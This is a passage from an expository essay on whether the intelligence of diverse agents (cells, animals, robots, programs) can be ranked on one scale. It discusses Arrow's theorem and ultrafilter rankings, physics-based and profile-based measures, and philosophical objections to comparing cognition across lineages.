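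Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the theory of elections, shows that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, only a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and rank any two candidates without regard to the others. Here the environments are the voters and the agents are the candidates, so a dictatorship would let one environment decide every comparison. Alexander shows that this is a bad test because, for any agent, there is another that ignores everything it senses and gets the same reward in that environment by replaying the first agent's actions.

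With infinitely many environments, there are other solutions, which the economists Kirman and Sondermann described in 1972. They use an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of environments that are enough to win a vote. The list follows four rules:

1. The empty set never wins.
2. A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
3. The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
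4. However one divides the environments into two groups, one of the groups wins.

The third rule prevents circular rankings. If P beats Q in one winning set and Q beats R in another, then P beats R wherever the two sets overlap, and the overlap is also a winning set. The rule also shows why three environments aren't enough. If environments 1 and 2 form a winning set, and so do 1 and 3, then environment 1 must be a winning set by itself, which makes it a dictator. An ultrafilter in which no single environment is a winning set is called free.

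Alexander proves that each choice of environments and ultrafilter gives a consistent ranking of all agents, with ties allowed. A single ranking is therefore possible, but different choices can produce rankings that disagree. Alexander sees this as an advantage, because different rankings may measure different kinds of intelligence.

The proof assumes that agents and environments behave deterministically and that total rewards are finite. It also counts a win by 10,000 points the same as a win by 0.00001. Alexander points out a possible loophole in the use of Arrow's theorem. The theorem assumes that a voter's choices in different elections are independent, but an environment's votes on different pairs of agents are related. He suspects that the loophole would be hard to exploit.

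These rankings have no practical use. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can produce an example of one. Under a free ultrafilter, a finite set of environments can never decide the ranking, so a tester could watch one agent beat another in a million environments and still have no evidence about which ranks higher.

The rankings don't reward versatility either. Suppose P gets full reward in every environment whose first observation is an even number, and nothing elsewhere, while Q does the reverse. A third agent waits for the first observation, then acts like whichever of the two will succeed. It gets full reward everywhere, but by Alexander's theorem it ties with either P or Q. This is because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning set, and the others don't affect the ranking. Legg and Hutter's sum would count the third agent's rewards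 from both halves.

Alexander cautions that the definition isn't suitable for people, because it assumes agents that stay the same from one environment to the next. The definition is useful because it allows proofs. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same election to study when the relative intelligence of two agents is preserved, because its authors couldn't prove such results for Legg and Hutter's measure.

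### The case for one number

Supporters of a single number argue that only a single number can be properly tested and refuted. If a score predicts that one agent will solve new mazes faster than another, a race can prove it wrong. But someone with ten separate measures can usually find one that fits the result.

This is a good argument against vague profiles, but experiments can refute separate measures one at a time. López-Díaz and Gershenson, for example, say that their account of anticipation fails if disturbing a system's internal anticipatory states has no specific effect on its behaviour beyond what external feedback explains. A single score is no easier to refute if its supporters can change the weights after each failed test.

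Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes a single number based on physics:

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

$W_{\text{causal}}$ is the work the agent causes in its surroundings, compared with what would have happened had it stayed passive. A second version counts only work towards a chosen goal. $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the amount of information, in nats, that the agent processes irreversibly, for example by erasing it. An agent scores highly if it does a lot of work while processing little information irreversibly.

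The definition doesn't specify a substrate, but Fagan concludes that the substrate matters. In one simulation, two systems have to identify the frequency of a signal. The first has an oscillator for each possible frequency, and the matching one synchronizes with the signal. The second is a digital counter that times the gaps between the signal's zero crossings and resets at each one. Resetting a $B$-bit counter dissipates at least $B \ln 2$ nats, so 100 resets of a 16-bit counter would dissipate about 1,100. Both systems identified every frequency correctly, but the oscillators were roughly a thousand times more efficient.

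A formula can apply to every substrate and still give different values for each. But the score then measures how efficiently a system does something, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of their definition of intelligence. The same program could rank above an amoeba on one computer and below it on another.

The simulations don't provide a common unit. Fagan replaces work with classification accuracy in one test, memory capacity in another and reduced prediction error in a third, and accepts that these substitutes needn't match numerically across systems. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the frequency detector is more intelligent than the memory system. Even if work were measured in joules, the scores would depend heavily on the surroundings. Someone who deliberately set off an avalanche with one shout would get a huge score, mostly because of the energy already stored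 in the snow.

### Profiles and maps

Solé and colleagues draw three maps instead of a single scale. The first is for systems without neurons, including single cells, slime moulds and xenobots, and its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The second is for animals with nervous systems and for artificial agents, and its axes are computational complexity, agency and the complexity of interactions between agents. The third is for pairs of humans and machines. The maps give no direct comparison between an amoeba and a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, because the amoeba belongs on the first map and the Roomba appears in the discussion of the third, as an instrument of its owner.

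All three maps have clusters separated by large gaps. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to accidents of evolution, physical limits and the habits of designers. However, the maps have no metric, so rescaling an axis could widen or narrow a gap. An empty corner would stay empty after rescaling, but it might be empty only because the researchers chose no examples that belong there.

The gap between organisms and machines on the second map also depends on how Solé and colleagues define agency. They mean the ability of a system to keep itself in existence, and suggest measuring it as

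$$\mathscr{A} = \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|$$

$J$ is the system's expected viability, summed over time, and $\pi$ is its policy. Agency is high if changing the policy greatly affects survival. A starving amoeba would score high on this measure. A chess program would score zero, however well it played, if its moves had no effect on whether it kept running. The measure captures a real difference between the two, but it doesn't show that the amoeba is better at pursuing goals.

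López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that other researchers often run together:

- *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the structures that keep it going.
- *Goal-directedness* means that it acts to stay viable.
- *Agency* means that it also uses internal anticipation to change how it deals with its surroundings.
- *Open-endedness* means that it can create new ways of sensing and acting, instead of choosing among existing ones.

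By this standard, many of the systems Levin calls agents might only be goal-directed. López-Díaz and Gershenson compare organisations by starting with a diagram of a self-maintaining system and deleting relations from it. A diagram ranks below the one it came from, but neither of two diagrams ranks above the other if each keeps a relation the other lacks. This is dominance where each dimension is whether a relation is present, and they stress that the ordering isn't an evolutionary ladder.

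They propose six measures, to be read together as a profile, and discuss how these would apply to some very different systems:

| System | What it does | What the profile would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic polymer vesicles | Grow and reproduce | Whether anything inside them anticipates the future, which López-Díaz and Gershenson doubt |
| The slime mould *Physarum* | Coordinates its body without a nervous system | Whether its internal oscillations predict its movements better than present stimuli do |
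| Xenobots | Move and organise themselves as groups of living cells | How much of their sensing and acting they organise themselves, and how much the experimenters impose |

The vesicles show why a single ranking would be misleading. They reproduce, which ordinary robots don't, but they probably anticipate less than a robot that plans its route. A profile can record both differences, as well as internal ones like those between Albantakis's simulated creatures.

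So far, this is a plan for research. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures provisional and give no measured profiles for these systems. A profile also doesn't tell people which agent to choose when they need only one, but the job can then determine how much weight each capacity gets. For example, someone who needs a floor cleaned has good reason to ignore reproduction.

### Does the context belong to the agent?

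In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks and that an agent has it only together with its context. They imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wanders around Manhattan and eventually reaches a museum, because the regular street grid limits how badly he can go wrong. Notto gets there sooner with a notebook. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his car. The streets and the notebook account for much of the difference between the men, so Barack and Jaegle count them as part of the system that navigates.

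Some researchers conclude that the intelligence of agents adapted to different niches can't be measured on a common scale. For example, a stone-age toolmaker would fail a modern aptitude test, and someone raised among helpful machines would fail a test of making hand axes. Combining test scores requires choosing how much each test counts. If one agent scores 1 on a first test and 0 on a second, while another scores 0.5 on both, their averages are equal only because the tests were given equal weight.

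Dowe and Hernández-Orallo define an agent's capacity as its score under the most favourable conditions. The tester still has to decide which help to allow, which is the problem Barack and Jaegle raise. Otto's most favourable conditions would include the notebook, and a chess beginner's might include a grandmaster telling them the moves.

Their argument rules out a ranking that holds for every task and environment, which is a weaker conclusion than "incommensurable" suggests. They accept comparisons on a particular task, so two agents can still be compared in the same maze. They also accept comparisons that use a chosen average. In both cases, it must be clear that the result depends on the choice of task or average. They allow some details to vary without creating a new context, but don't say which ones.

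### Do the words still mean the same thing?

The philosopher Fred Adams objects that words such as "memory" change meaning when biologists apply them to cells. A person can remember a particular afternoon and be wrong about it, whereas a cell's "memory" may be only a chemical trace that alters its next response. If so, putting both on one scale of memory compares two different things.

Levin and Chis-Ciure reply that a concept is justified by the discoveries it produces. Kukushkin and colleagues' experiment on spaced pulses is a good example, because the idea for it came from the study of human memory. Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, likewise say that experiments should determine where the tools of behavioural science are useful.

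This reply justifies using the word to guide experiments, but not the claim that cells and people have the same ability. A mistaken concept can also be productive. In the 1820s, Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of heat engines while thinking of heat as a fluid, and the limit still held after physicists abandoned the fluid theory. Mutual information answers Adams better, because "bits about past inputs" has the same definition for a cell and a person. His objection then applies to calling those bits memory, and to assuming that a system with more of them has more of what people have.

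The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that functions can't be separated from their lineage. Bat and fly wings both produce flight, but they evolved separately, so biologists don't treat them as the same structure. If cognitive functions work this way, learning in a cell and learning in a person may be different functions even when they look alike, and a chess program has no biological lineage to compare.

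The appeal to discoveries works better here. Engineers can measure the lift of bat, fly and aircraft wings without asking where each came from, and what they learn about one may help with another. Xenobots are also a problem for a strict version of Figdor's view, because their cells have ancestors but none of those ancestors lived as a xenobot. Still, lineage matters for explanation. Similar lift doesn't mean a fly's wing has bones like a bat's, and similar learning curves don't mean a cell and a brain learn by the same mechanism.

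In 2024, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued that an organism has to work out what is relevant to it in a world that doesn't come divided into problems, whereas an algorithm works on a problem that someone has already defined. A test with fixed inputs, actions and goals would therefore leave out an organism's most distinctive ability, which is working out what is relevant.

Levin and Chis-Ciure can cite the flatworm in barium, which solved an unfamiliar problem. Their estimate of its search efficiency takes the list of relevant genes as given, so it leaves out how the worm determines which genes are relevant, the step that Jaeger and colleagues consider distinctive. The measure would still omit this step even if researchers used it to find new questions about worms.

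Jaeger and colleagues' claim is also difficult to test. If one program fails to work out what is relevant, another might still succeed, so failures alone can't show that no algorithm could do it. Even if they are right, an experimenter can still give an organism and a program the same already defined problem and compare how well they solve it.
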